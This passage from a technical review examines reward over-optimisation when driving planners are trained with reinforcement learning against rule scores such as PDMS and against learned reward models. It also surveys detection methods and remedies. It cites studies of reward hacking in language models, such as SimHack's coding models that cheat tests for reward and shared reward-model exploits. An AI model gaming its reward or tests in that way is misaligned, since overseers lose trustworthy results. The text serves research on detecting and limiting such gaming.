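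The controller also keeps some faults in the plan from affecting the score, because the scoring program grades the simulated car's motion. Reinforcement learning raised the peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but raised the simulated car's peak only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². The policy therefore loses almost no score for the more erratic plan. In 522 of the 12,146 navtest scenes, its plan has the car move forward and then back by more than 5 centimetres within the first second, up from 14 scenes before reinforcement learning.

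Zhu and colleagues confirmed this by editing finished plans. Averaging each waypoint of DiffusionDriveV2's plans with its neighbours removed 70 to 74% of the zigzag and moved the waypoints by about 40 centimetres on average, but changed the PDMS by less than 0.01. Smoothing the speeds along each of Qwen-Drive's paths nearly halved the sharpest speed change and lowered the PDMS by 0.0002. During training, smoother plans would therefore have brought these policies almost no extra reward.

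### The same policies before and after training

The next table gives averages on navtest before and after reinforcement learning. Jitter is the sum of the changes in how sharply the path turns. A steady bend has zero jitter, while a plan that swings 5 degrees to either side at every waypoint has a jitter of about 2.1 radians. The last column gives the largest distance between the plan and the path the simulated car drove.

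| Policy | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Jitter (rad) | Gap between plan and drive (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.58 → 0.89 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.58 → 0.98 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.56 |
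| DiffusionDrive, v1 → v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.58 → 1.24 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.75 |

PDMS rose for every policy. Both ReCogDrive policies and DiffusionDrive got worse on all the other measures, which PDMS either leaves out or barely reflects. The DiffusionDrive comparison uses two released versions, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. Qwen-Drive's changes are smaller, and its drop in driving direction could be due to chance. Its plans became uneven mainly in speed, which jitter doesn't measure.

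Training on a flawed rule doesn't always make driving worse in ways the rule doesn't measure. NoRD's PDMS rose the most, and its direction, lane keeping and jitter improved too. It had the most room to improve, because its imitation-trained version was much weaker than the others. It also chooses from a fixed vocabulary of human trajectories, so it can't plan a zigzag that isn't in the vocabulary. Zhu and colleagues mention the vocabulary as a possible explanation but don't test it.

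NoRD's average progress score rose by 0.091, although its plans became slower and shorter. The score rose mostly because PDMS counts progress as zero when a plan fails a gate, and the share of plans that passed both gates rose from 82% to 92%. Among those plans, progress hardly changed. Passing the gates more often may also explain some of the progress that *DriveReward*'s policies gained, since they got better at staying on the road. It can't explain IRL-VLA's gain, because its policy failed the collision and drivable-area gates more often after training.

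### Gains that reverse without the controller

These results come from single plans, whereas in the 288 replanning scenes described earlier, each plan affects the next plan's starting state. The scenes come from WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves, and an earlier planner had failed in each of them. The table gives Zhu and colleagues' results with the controller and with playback, in which the car moves exactly as planned.

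| Policy | PDMS with the controller | Change | PDMS with playback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |

Before reinforcement learning, all four policies did better with playback than with the controller. Afterwards, the two ReCogDrive policies and Qwen-Drive did much better with the controller, the condition their reward was based on. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 to 111 with playback and fell from 66 to 27 with the controller.

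Qwen-Drive's speeds show how this happened. Suppose one plan has the car at 8 m/s after half a second and at 7 m/s after a full second. The car drives for half a second and reaches 8 m/s. The next plan asks for 9.2 m/s at the moment for which the old plan had 7. In symbols, with $\hat v_k(t)$ as the speed that plan $k$ predicts $t$ seconds ahead,

$$\underbrace{v_{k+1}-v_k}_{+1.2} \;=\; \underbrace{\hat v_{k-1}(1.0)-\hat v_{k-1}(0.5)}_{-1.0,\ \text{planned slowdown}} \;+\; \underbrace{\hat v_k(0.5)-\hat v_{k-1}(1.0)}_{+2.2,\ \text{revision}}$$

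The car can keep speeding up even when every plan includes a slowdown, because the next plan replaces the slowdown before it happens. In an earlier playback run on 287 of the scenes, 83% of the reinforcement-trained policy's plans slowed down between half a second and one second ahead. Yet its revisions raised the planned speed by an average of 2.18 m/s, while the imitation-trained policy's revisions lowered it by an average of 0.26 m/s. All seven revisions were upward in 196 scenes with the reinforcement-trained policy and in one scene with the imitation-trained policy.

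In one scene, the reinforcement-trained policy approaches a junction at 4.9 m/s, reaches 17.1 m/s within four seconds and leaves the road. The imitation-trained policy stops, then continues towards the junction at about 3 m/s and stays on the road. Zhu and colleagues picked this scene from 19 in which the two policies differed about as sharply, but the reinforcement-trained policy often sped up. It ended 249 scenes more than 2 m/s faster than it began them, compared with 26 for the imitation-trained policy.

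The cause of the reversal is less certain. When the car followed Qwen-Drive's first plan for the full four seconds, switching from the controller to playback changed the score by only 0.005, so the damage seems to build up through replanning. The controller may hide quirks that training did not penalize and that matter only when the car follows the plans exactly, but Zhu and colleagues did not isolate any such quirk. Qwen-Drive's plans did not become harder to follow in general, since the gap between the planned and driven paths shrank.

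The playback results show that the gains depend on the particular controller used with the policy. A reward model trained on the same grades would reproduce this dependence, because its labels already include the effect of the controller's smoothing. The results don't mean that these policies would speed off the road in real cars, since real cars have controllers too.

### An older critique of driving rewards

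*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) had already found serious faults in hand-written driving rewards. It reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and proposed eight checks for reward functions.

The simplest check compares a trip that crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could calculate gave the crash a higher total reward. PDMS passes this check. A crash with another vehicle scores 0, while a stationary car that breaks no rule and makes no progress scores $7/12$, or about 0.58.

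Another check asks how much crash risk a reward accepts. If a trip has a probability $p$ of success and otherwise ends in a crash, the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Knox and colleagues converted the result into kilometres per collision. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would give an acceptable score to a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

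PDMS can reward a policy for taking a high risk of crashing. For a car waiting at a junction, going scores 1 if all is well and 0 after a crash with another vehicle, while waiting scores $7/12$. A policy that maximises average PDMS should therefore go whenever the risk of a crash is below $5/12$, or 42%. It should also prefer a fast plan that scores 1 unless it crashes to a careful plan that covers 60% of the distance, as long as the fast plan's crash risk is below 17%. Under EPDMS, the two limits are 31% and 12.5%. All these risks are for only four seconds of driving.

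This fault hardly matters when the rule only ranks policies that all try to avoid crashes. But when the rule is used as a reward, it determines how much crash risk a policy should accept for more progress, and it penalizes crashes far too little. That may be why the policies in *DriveReward* trained on the true PDMS made more progress but also had slightly more collisions.

Instead of setting a higher penalty, developers can set the share of trajectories that may break a rule, as in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026). Training raises the penalty's weight while the policy exceeds that share and lowers it once it no longer does. The developer then has to choose an acceptable rate of violations rather than guess a weight.

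Knox and colleagues also criticised rewards that prescribe how to drive instead of measuring the results. They found such terms in 13 of the 19 papers, including rewards for staying near the lane centre, steering straight and not changing lanes. These habits usually accompany good driving, but a policy can earn reward for them while driving worse. PDMS mostly avoids this problem because it scores outcomes such as collisions and progress. EPDMS is worse because its lane-keeping term rewards staying near the lane centre even when moving over would give a cyclist more room.

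The newer rules have improved in two other ways. The formulas and code for PDMS and EPDMS are public, whereas only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely fully described its reward and training task. Both rules also multiply by their gates, while the older rewards mostly added everything up. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for multiplying. Its reward is based on completing the route, and infractions either reduce that reward multiplicatively or end the run. With larger training batches, PPO kept improving under this reward but failed to optimise a popular summed reward.

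Learned rewards have these problems too. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to judge a learned reward without already knowing what good driving is worth. But their checks need only a few scored trajectories, so developers can run them on a reward model as easily as on a formula.

### A filter that changed the training labels

EPDMS has a filter that removes the penalty for any fault the human driver also commits. Cao and colleagues intended it to handle faulty annotations and to allow justified manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get past an obstacle.

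*When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the filter has a different effect when the program produces training labels for the scorer GTRS-Dense. If the human fails a term, the label generator marks all 16,384 trajectories in the scorer's vocabulary as passing it. The human may have failed the term because of an obstacle, but that doesn't justify every other trajectory that fails it.

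Guo and colleagues reran the generator without the filter on all 103,288 training scenes. In 10.9% of them, the filter had erased a difference between passing and failing trajectories that the scorer would have learned from. Most of these cases involved lane keeping. In a typical case, 14,391 of the 16,384 trajectories failed without the filter, and all of them passed with it.

The fault carried over to the scorer. Guo and colleagues measured how often it ranked a trajectory that keeps its lane above one that doesn't, where guessing would give 50%. On test scenes where the human had failed lane keeping, the median was 71%, compared with 98% on other scenes with similar numbers of failing trajectories. To check whether scenes in which the human leaves the lane centre are just harder to judge, they trained the released scorer for another 300 steps on either the published labels or unfiltered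 ones. The unfiltered labels gave a result 11 to 13 percentage points higher than the published ones, so the filter caused at least part of the gap.

With the unfiltered labels, the scorer also chose plans that kept their lane more often. In scenes where the human had failed one of the tests, the lane-keeping score rose by 2.5 to 3.5 points out of 100. But successive plans became less consistent. These changes are direct evidence that a learned scorer copies a fault in its rule, although the total EPDMS, calculated without the filter, did not clearly change.

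A scorer trained on the old labels keeps the rule's faults even after the rule is corrected. In September 2025, NAVSIM's developers changed how the evaluator calculates the total after filtering, and *WA-JEPA* (2026) marks scores from the old version with an asterisk. After this change, the filter can still overwrite the individual sub-scores that GTRS-Dense learns from.

The filter can also hide a software fault. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software set-up in which a numerical error sent the simulated car kilometres off the road, whether it was following the human's path or a policy's plan. The human therefore failed most of the tests, and the filter excused the policies from those tests. A program that drives straight ahead with no information about other road users scored 79.6 out of 100, above the human's 74.0.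 When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the program scored 13.3 and the human 88.9.

Replacing one numerical solver fixed the error, so the scoring formula did not cause it. Guo and colleagues checked their own rerun of the training scenes for the same failure and found no simulated human path that strayed more than 20 metres. The altered lane-keeping labels are therefore a separate problem.

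### How much a wider rule helps

An obvious reply to the faults in PDMS is to use a rule that grades more, such as EPDMS. Zhu and colleagues applied it to the policies that had trained on PDMS or similar rewards. The table shows how much reinforcement learning changed each policy's score on the 450 navhard scenes:

| Policy | PDMS | Same plans graded by EPDMS | Full EPDMS, first stage | Full EPDMS, both stages |
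|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.105 | +0.077 | 0.000 | −0.008 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.079 | +0.060 | −0.015 | −0.008 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.063 | +0.062 | −0.003 | +0.003 |
| DiffusionDrive, v1 → v2 | +0.028 | 0.000 | – | – |
| NoRD | +0.152 | +0.145 | +0.143 | +0.079 |

Most policies' gains fell only moderately when the same plans were regraded without extended comfort. The full test includes extended comfort and has the policies plan again from rendered images. In that test, both ReCogDrive policies and Qwen-Drive lost their gains, while NoRD kept a clear improvement.

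Extended comfort can account for most of this. In the first stage, it fell from 0.76 to 0.33 for ReCogDrive-2B, from 0.77 to 0.20 for ReCogDrive-8B and from 0.81 to 0.34 for Qwen-Drive. It has 2 of the 16 weight points in EPDMS, so these drops lower the score by roughly 0.05 to 0.07, about as much as the policies had gained. The rendered images may explain some of the rest. Extended comfort is also the only sub-score that IRL-VLA's reward model leaves out, so a similar reward model would miss most of what EPDMS detects here.

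Adding a term to the objective also seems to keep the search from lowering that term's score. When TOAD searched with a version of the scorer that includes driving direction, the direction score of its chosen plans rose slightly, from 0.993 to 0.994 on the original scenes and from 0.937 to 0.939 on the rendered ones. The two versions of the scorer differ in other ways, so the extra term may not be the only reason.

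EPDMS still has other faults. In 269 navhard scenes, several of DiffusionDriveV2's candidate plans tie for the best score, compared with 274 scenes under PDMS. Its added terms all grade the car's motion after the controller has smoothed it. Zhu and colleagues tried three continuous comfort scores in place of the pass-or-fail test, and DiffusionDriveV2 kept 65 to 98% of its lead over the first version. They did not train any policy on EPDMS, so their results show that EPDMS detects side effects of training on PDMS, but not which new side effects training on EPDMS would cause.

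## How over-optimisation is detected

Comparing the learned score with the rule score can expose errors in the reward model, but not faults the model learned from the scoring rule. Detecting those faults requires other measurements, such as how well the policy drives in a closed-loop simulator.

### The gap curve

The most direct check is to compare the reward model's scores with the scoring program's throughout training. Developers save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. Each checkpoint plans in a fixed set of annotated scenes that neither the policy nor the reward model trained on. The reward model and the scoring program both grade these plans, and developers plot each average score against the checkpoint's KL divergence from the reference policy. For a diffusion policy, that divergence is the single-step formula given earlier, summed over the denoising steps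 and averaged over trajectories from the checkpoint.

The numbers in this table are invented:

| Policy updates | KL divergence | Learned score | Rule score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 1.6 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 3,000 | 3.6 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

The sign of over-optimisation is a rule score that falls while the learned score rises. The rule score peaks at 1,000 updates, and by 3,000 the policy is worse than when it started, but anyone watching only the learned score would keep training. The gap between the two scores widens from the beginning. That early widening isn't yet over-optimisation, because selecting on an imperfect score always favours some behaviour that the score overrates, and the policy is still improving.

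A small fall in the score can be noise. If the difference between two checkpoints' scores in a single scene has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average difference has a standard error of 0.002 over the 12,146 navtest scenes and 0.013 over 244 scenes. The fall from 0.83 to 0.82 would then be distinguishable from noise only on the larger set. Scenes from the same recording also resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. Developers who use the curve to pick the best checkpoint need fresh scenes to measure how good it is.

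Recent language-model training has produced curves of this shape. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained with rewards from a grading rubric reached its best held-out score on medical questions, 31.2%, at around step 240. Its held-out score then fell while the proxy score, which corresponds to the learned score here, kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the gap between the two scores had grown from 29 to 44 points.

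Plotting against KL divergence instead of updates makes it easier to compare runs with different learning rates, but it works badly for comparing different kinds of optimisation, as Gao and colleagues point out. Some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting either score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while barely raising the divergence. When they plotted against the learned score instead, their curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ selection looked much more alike. The learned score is probably the better axis for comparing a trained driving policy with a search like TOAD's, whose results declined after about five rounds.

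The gap curve treats the rule score as the truth. A policy that learns to run stop signs would show two rising lines.

### Testing the reward model on the policy's current plans

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy once, on trajectories from the same sources as its training data. This measurement becomes outdated when the policy changes. In the earlier example with undetected collisions, the reward model's accuracy on the original test set would have stayed the same throughout training.

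To fix this, developers repeat the test at each checkpoint. The policy proposes new plans, the scoring program grades them, and developers compare those grades with the reward model's predictions. The most useful number is probably the share of plans failing a gate that the reward model still passes. If this share is higher than on the original test set, or if the reward model ranks the plans within a scene less accurately, training has moved the policy to plans that the reward model can't score reliably.

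Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, measured how much a change of candidates matters. Their planner, DriveSTA, generates 64 proposals per scene, and a second stage refines all 64 in 12 denoising steps. Each stage has its own scorer, which learned from that stage's trajectories. In all 12,146 navtest scenes, both scorers chose from the same initial proposals and the same refined trajectories. The table gives the PDMS of their choices:

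| | Initial proposals | Refined trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 scorer | 94.42 | 93.53 |
| Stage 2 scorer | 93.86 | 94.72 |

Each scorer does better on candidates from its own stage. The Stage 1 scorer's drop of 0.9 points seems to come from poorer selection rather than worse candidates. In a separate sample of 128 scenes, refinement raised the average candidate's PDMS from 75.2 to 81.1, while the best candidate stayed at about 99.8.

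The experiment has some weaknesses: the Stage 2 scorer also receives video, each configuration had one training run, and the Stage 1 checkpoint was the best of 25 on these same scenes with its own proposals. But a scorer that was simply better would have won in both columns. The effect is small, but the refined trajectories are only one step from the proposals, and thousands of policy updates could produce a much larger shift.

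Rao and colleagues also report regret, which is the best candidate's rule score minus the chosen candidate's. Regret measures selection errors directly, but it can rise while driving improves. In one comparison, better training targets raised the best candidate's score from 96.9 to 99.8 and the chosen candidate's from 93.2 to 94.8, so regret grew from 3.7 to 5.0.

Work outside driving also suggests that accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to a learned model's accuracy during policy training. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a learned world model, reports that updated policies make different mistakes from those the model was fitted to. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes language reward models that reason before they grade. On validation tasks, they beat models that only give an answer, but the advantage shrank and often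 reversed once policies trained against them. It would be worth checking whether the accuracy that *DriveReward* gained from written assessments persists once policies train against it.

### Disagreement between reward models

Developers can look for unfamiliar plans without running the scoring program. They train several reward models from different random starting weights and use each one to score the current policy's plans. If five models give a plan 0.95, 0.93, 0.20, 0.94 and 0.15, at least some of them are badly wrong. Disagreement that grows as training continues is a warning sign. Developers can measure it by the spread of scores for each plan or by the rank correlation between the models' scores.

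In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this on language models. For each of three tasks at each of three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five pretrained networks five times. The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The largest ones judging summaries, for example, averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. After a policy had trained against one of the models, their scores for the policy's outputs differed more, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Scores differed more between models built on different pretrained networks than between models that shared one.

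Reward models in a group can agree on a score that is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found several exploits that every model in a group rewarded. The share of a chatbot's answers written as lists rose from roughly 8% in the training data to about 50%. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. The reward models had learned the same associations from the same data, so they made similar errors on outputs far from that data. Disagreement between models tends to be informative near the line between good and bad outputs, but less so far from the training data, where a policy may end up.

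Driving reward models could easily share errors in this way. IRL-VLA's sub-score heads all use the same bird's-eye-view map, so if a dark parked car is missing from the map's features, retraining the heads with new random weights won't restore it. Disagreement between reward models with separate image networks would probably be more useful, but these models would still all reproduce the faults of EPDMS because the same program generates their labels.

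### Failures that an average hides

A rule score can also rise while one type of failure becomes more common, so developers should plot every sub-score separately, including those the reward leaves out. The typical warning sign is an increase in progress along with more collisions or road departures, as in IRL-VLA's results.

Plotting the predicted sub-scores next to the true ones shows whether the reward model failed to predict the extra crashes, or predicted them but the progress score outweighed them.

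Even sub-scores can be too coarse to reveal over-optimisation. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a model that judges camera images. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

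Robometer's overall accuracy had given no warning. On the initial policy's attempts, a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures, that figure was 54%, barely better than guessing. These made up only about 17% of the failures, and successes outscored the rest about 91% of the time:

$$0.85 \approx 0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91$$

Luo and colleagues derive a check that developers can run before training. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that maximises the reward is

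$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{\hat R(\tau)/\beta}$$

so a type of outcome becomes more common if its learned score is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. Most of the robot's early attempts were failures with low scores. A wrong-drawer attempt scored well above them, and training turned some of them into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures. The check sorts the initial policy's attempts by outcome and looks for failures that score above their competitors. In a second task, stacking cubes, it flagged one of three arrangements. Training then raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, and did not raise them in the other two.

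A driving version could sort the initial policy's plans by the gate they fail, then compare the learned scores in each category with those of other plans for the same scenes. IRL-VLA's update makes the same comparison, favouring plans that score above their group's average. If some colliding plans regularly score above that average, training would probably make them more common, even if the reward model grades most other collisions correctly. The check can miss failures that the initial policy never produces.

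### Driving in closed loop

Developers run the checkpoints in a closed-loop simulator, where small faults can add up, and check whether the results get worse while the rule score rises. This can catch problems that sub-scores miss, such as the loss of comfort in *DriveReward*'s larger policy and the reversed gains in Zhu and colleagues' playback test.

Closed-loop runs are slow, and their results can vary by about 5 points for the same model. It would therefore be useful if NAVSIM scores predicted them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for 15 planners, of which eight had scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Rank correlation compares only the order of the planners, and 1 means the same order:

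| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.90 |
| Ego progress | 0.83 |
| Drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

The low correlation for collisions doesn't show that avoiding them matters little. Seven of the eight planners have nearly the same collision score, between 97.8 and 98.6. The eighth, SafeDrive, has the best collision score, 99.5, but ranks fifth in Bench2Drive. Without SafeDrive, the correlation would be 0.67.

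SafeDrive also ranks third on PDMS. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower rank in Bench2Drive to overcautious driving, which incurs penalties for slowness. This explanation is doubtful because SafeDrive ranks third on progress too, ahead of two planners that beat it in Bench2Drive, and the scoring protocol Wang and colleagues used reports slow driving separately from the driving score. Their advice to publish sub-scores alongside the total is still sound.

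Eight planners are also too few to compare scoring formulas. Multiplying only the collision, drivable-area and progress scores gives a correlation of 0.90, the same as the full PDMS, and so does adding the drivable-area and progress scores. The correlations also come from finished planners, not successive checkpoints of one policy.

Pseudo-simulation, the two-stage test in NAVSIM version 2, needs less computation than closed-loop simulation. It runs the planner an average of 13 times per scene, once on the real recording and 12 times on pre-rendered views, while an eight-second closed-loop run needs 80 planner runs. Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the two-stage score and nuPlan's closed-loop score, so the two-stage score accounts for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with about 70% for a single stage. The correlation stayed above 0.85 with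 only a quarter of the rendered views.

The second stage mostly tests how well a policy copes with positions off the human's path, not with rendered images. When Cao and colleagues gave one camera-based planner rendered copies of the original views, its EPDMS fell only from 62.3 to 61.0, but from the shifted positions it fell to 44.2. They left traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort out of the correlation study because nuPlan's closed-loop score doesn't support them, and they make no claim about real roads.

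### Forecasting the onset

These checks detect over-optimisation after it has started, or at best flag a failure that is likely to spread. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to forecast the onset of over-optimisation in language models that learn to write code and can get full reward by cheating the tests. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts cheat.

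For each coding problem, SimHack keeps track of the probabilities that an attempt is correct, cheats, or does something else. In simplified form, a table of these probabilities $S_t$ changes at each step according to

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $B_t$ counts the behaviours in the latest batch of attempts, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are functions fitted to earlier training runs. A successful cheat on one problem can therefore make cheating more likely on others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of likely onset times.

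Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then forecast the onset of cheating in eight new training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Five real runs of each set-up gave a worse estimate, with an error of 23.5%, because onset varies so much between repeated runs. How often a model cheated before training did not determine the onset. Cheating began earlier when the model made more attempts per problem or when the problems were ordered from easy to hard.

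SimHack can only forecast cheating that a detector can already detect. A driving version would need past runs with over-optimisation and a way to label the plans responsible, such as those with a high learned score and a rule score of 0.

### Recordings without maps or object labels

The gap curve, the accuracy test, the true sub-scores and pseudo-simulation all depend on the scoring program, so none of them works on recordings without maps and object labels. A driving version of SimHack would have the same limitation if it labelled plans with the rule score.

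Developers can measure disagreement between reward models using only sensor data and trajectories. They can also compute speed, acceleration, jerk and the consistency of successive plans from the trajectories. Developers can use a sudden increase in speed to identify plans to inspect, though it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. They can still run closed-loop tests in CARLA, because the simulator provides its own map and the position of every vehicle.

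When no rule score is available, a separately trained scorer can replace it. In *MEND* (2026), an image generator trained against a predictor of aesthetic quality raised its score from 5.2 to 9.7, while its scores from every other evaluator fell sharply. The separate scorer should be trained on different data from the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the smaller reward models used in training, and also with a general-purpose language model not trained on those preferences. The evaluation with the language model revealed more over-optimisation. Similarly, two driving scorers trained on NAVSIM grades would tend to miss the same faults.

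Otherwise, developers have to run the main checks on annotated scenes and assume that the results hold elsewhere. That assumption is weakest for recordings from unfamiliar places, where the reward model may make new errors that developers cannot detect with any scoring program.

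## How over-optimisation is limited

Developers can restrict the policy, lower the predicted reward where it is uncertain, train the reward model on new data, or reject individual updates. Most of the evidence comes from language models, simulated robots and small games, because few driving papers have tested these remedies on a policy trained against a reward model.

### Staying close to the reference policy

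A KL penalty, an imitation loss like IRL-VLA's, a vocabulary of smooth trajectories like DreamerAD's, and early stopping all keep the policy's plans near those in the reward model's training data. Developers can use these methods without knowing where the reward model is wrong. But the methods also limit real improvements, and a KL penalty works well only if exploiting an error takes the policy further from the reference policy than driving better does.

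Suppose the reference policy has an average learned score of 0.70. A better policy would score 0.80 at a KL divergence of 0.5, and a policy that exploits an error would score 0.95. If training subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the better policy beats the reference only when

$$0.80-0.5\beta > 0.70, \qquad \text{so } \beta < 0.2$$

If the exploit has a KL divergence of 2.0, the better policy beats it whenever $\beta$ is above 0.1, so any value between 0.1 and 0.2 works. If the exploit's divergence is only 0.6, $\beta$ would have to exceed 1.5, but with a penalty that strong, the reference also beats the better policy, so no weight gives the right result.

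Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often a suitable weight exists in four small grid games whose rewards have loopholes. For each game, they compared a safe starting policy, a policy trained on the intended task and a policy that exploited the loophole, measuring divergence by how often the policies visit each situation. When the policies chose actions with some randomness, favouring higher-valued actions, no weight put the intended policy first in any of the ten runs of three games, but every run of the fourth game had a suitable weight. When the policies nearly always took the highest-valued action, a suitable weight existed in 0 to 60% of runs, depending on the game and the divergence measure.

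### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A more selective remedy lowers the score only where the reward model may be wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed such a penalty for policies trained inside a world model learned from recorded data. Written for a reward model that grades whole trajectories, it is

$$\tilde R(\tau) = \hat R(\tau) - \lambda\, u(\tau)$$

where $u$ estimates the size of the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

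Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $u$ is never smaller than the actual error. The penalised score then never exceeds the rule score. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest average penalised score, it follows for every other policy $\pi$ that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[R] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat R-u] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat R-u] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]$$

So $\hat\pi$ is worse than $\pi$ by at most twice the average uncertainty on $\pi$'s plans. If the reward model is reliable on the reference policy's plans, training can't make the policy much worse than the reference. Yu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for world models, where $\lambda$ must also cover the effect of a wrong prediction on all later rewards.

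In practice, nobody has an estimate that is guaranteed to cover every error. MOPO trains several networks that each predict an average and a standard deviation, and it uses the largest standard deviation as $u$. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no such guarantee, and they tune $\lambda$. Another common choice for $u$ is the disagreement between networks.

Suppose five reward models grade two plans. The careful plan is good, and the other clips a parked car that only one of the five models partly detects:

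| | Careful plan | Plan that clips the car |
|---|---|---|
| Five learned scores | 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83, 0.84 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.820 | 0.864 |
| Standard deviation | 0.014 | 0.182 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × standard deviation | 0.813 | 0.773 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Lowest score | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The collision has the higher mean score. Subtracting half the standard deviation reverses the ranking, and so does taking the lowest score. Subtracting half the variance doesn't, because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is small, and the weight on it would have to be above 1.33 to reverse the ranking. As *UNIQ* (2026) points out, the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task, so a weight that works in one setting may have no effect in another. If all five models had missed the car, their scores would have agreed and no weight would have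 corrected the ranking.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on twelve datasets recorded from three simulated robots. It beat MBPO, the unpenalised method it builds on, on eleven of them. It also did well when a task required behaviour that the recordings didn't contain. In one task, the recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, but the new reward was for running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded run and 14 for MBPO. A policy held close to the recordings would have had trouble matching MOPO's score.

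The exception among the twelve was a dataset for a one-legged hopping robot in which half the recordings came from an expert. The robot scored 23.7 with MOPO, 56.0 with MBPO and 111.9 with plain imitation, on a scale where an expert scores 100. This is a concern for driving because driving logs also consist mostly of competent behaviour. However, MOPO beat imitation on the other two robots' half-expert datasets, so expert data isn't always a problem for it.

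Penalising uncertainty can also steer the policy away from good plans. If the reward model already underrates an unusual but correct swerve, the penalty lowers its score further. *Puzzle it Out* (2026) raises this objection and leaves the reward unchanged, but trains less often on uncertain predicted experience.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried these ideas on the language-model experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large reward model supplies the true score. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores in two cautious ways:

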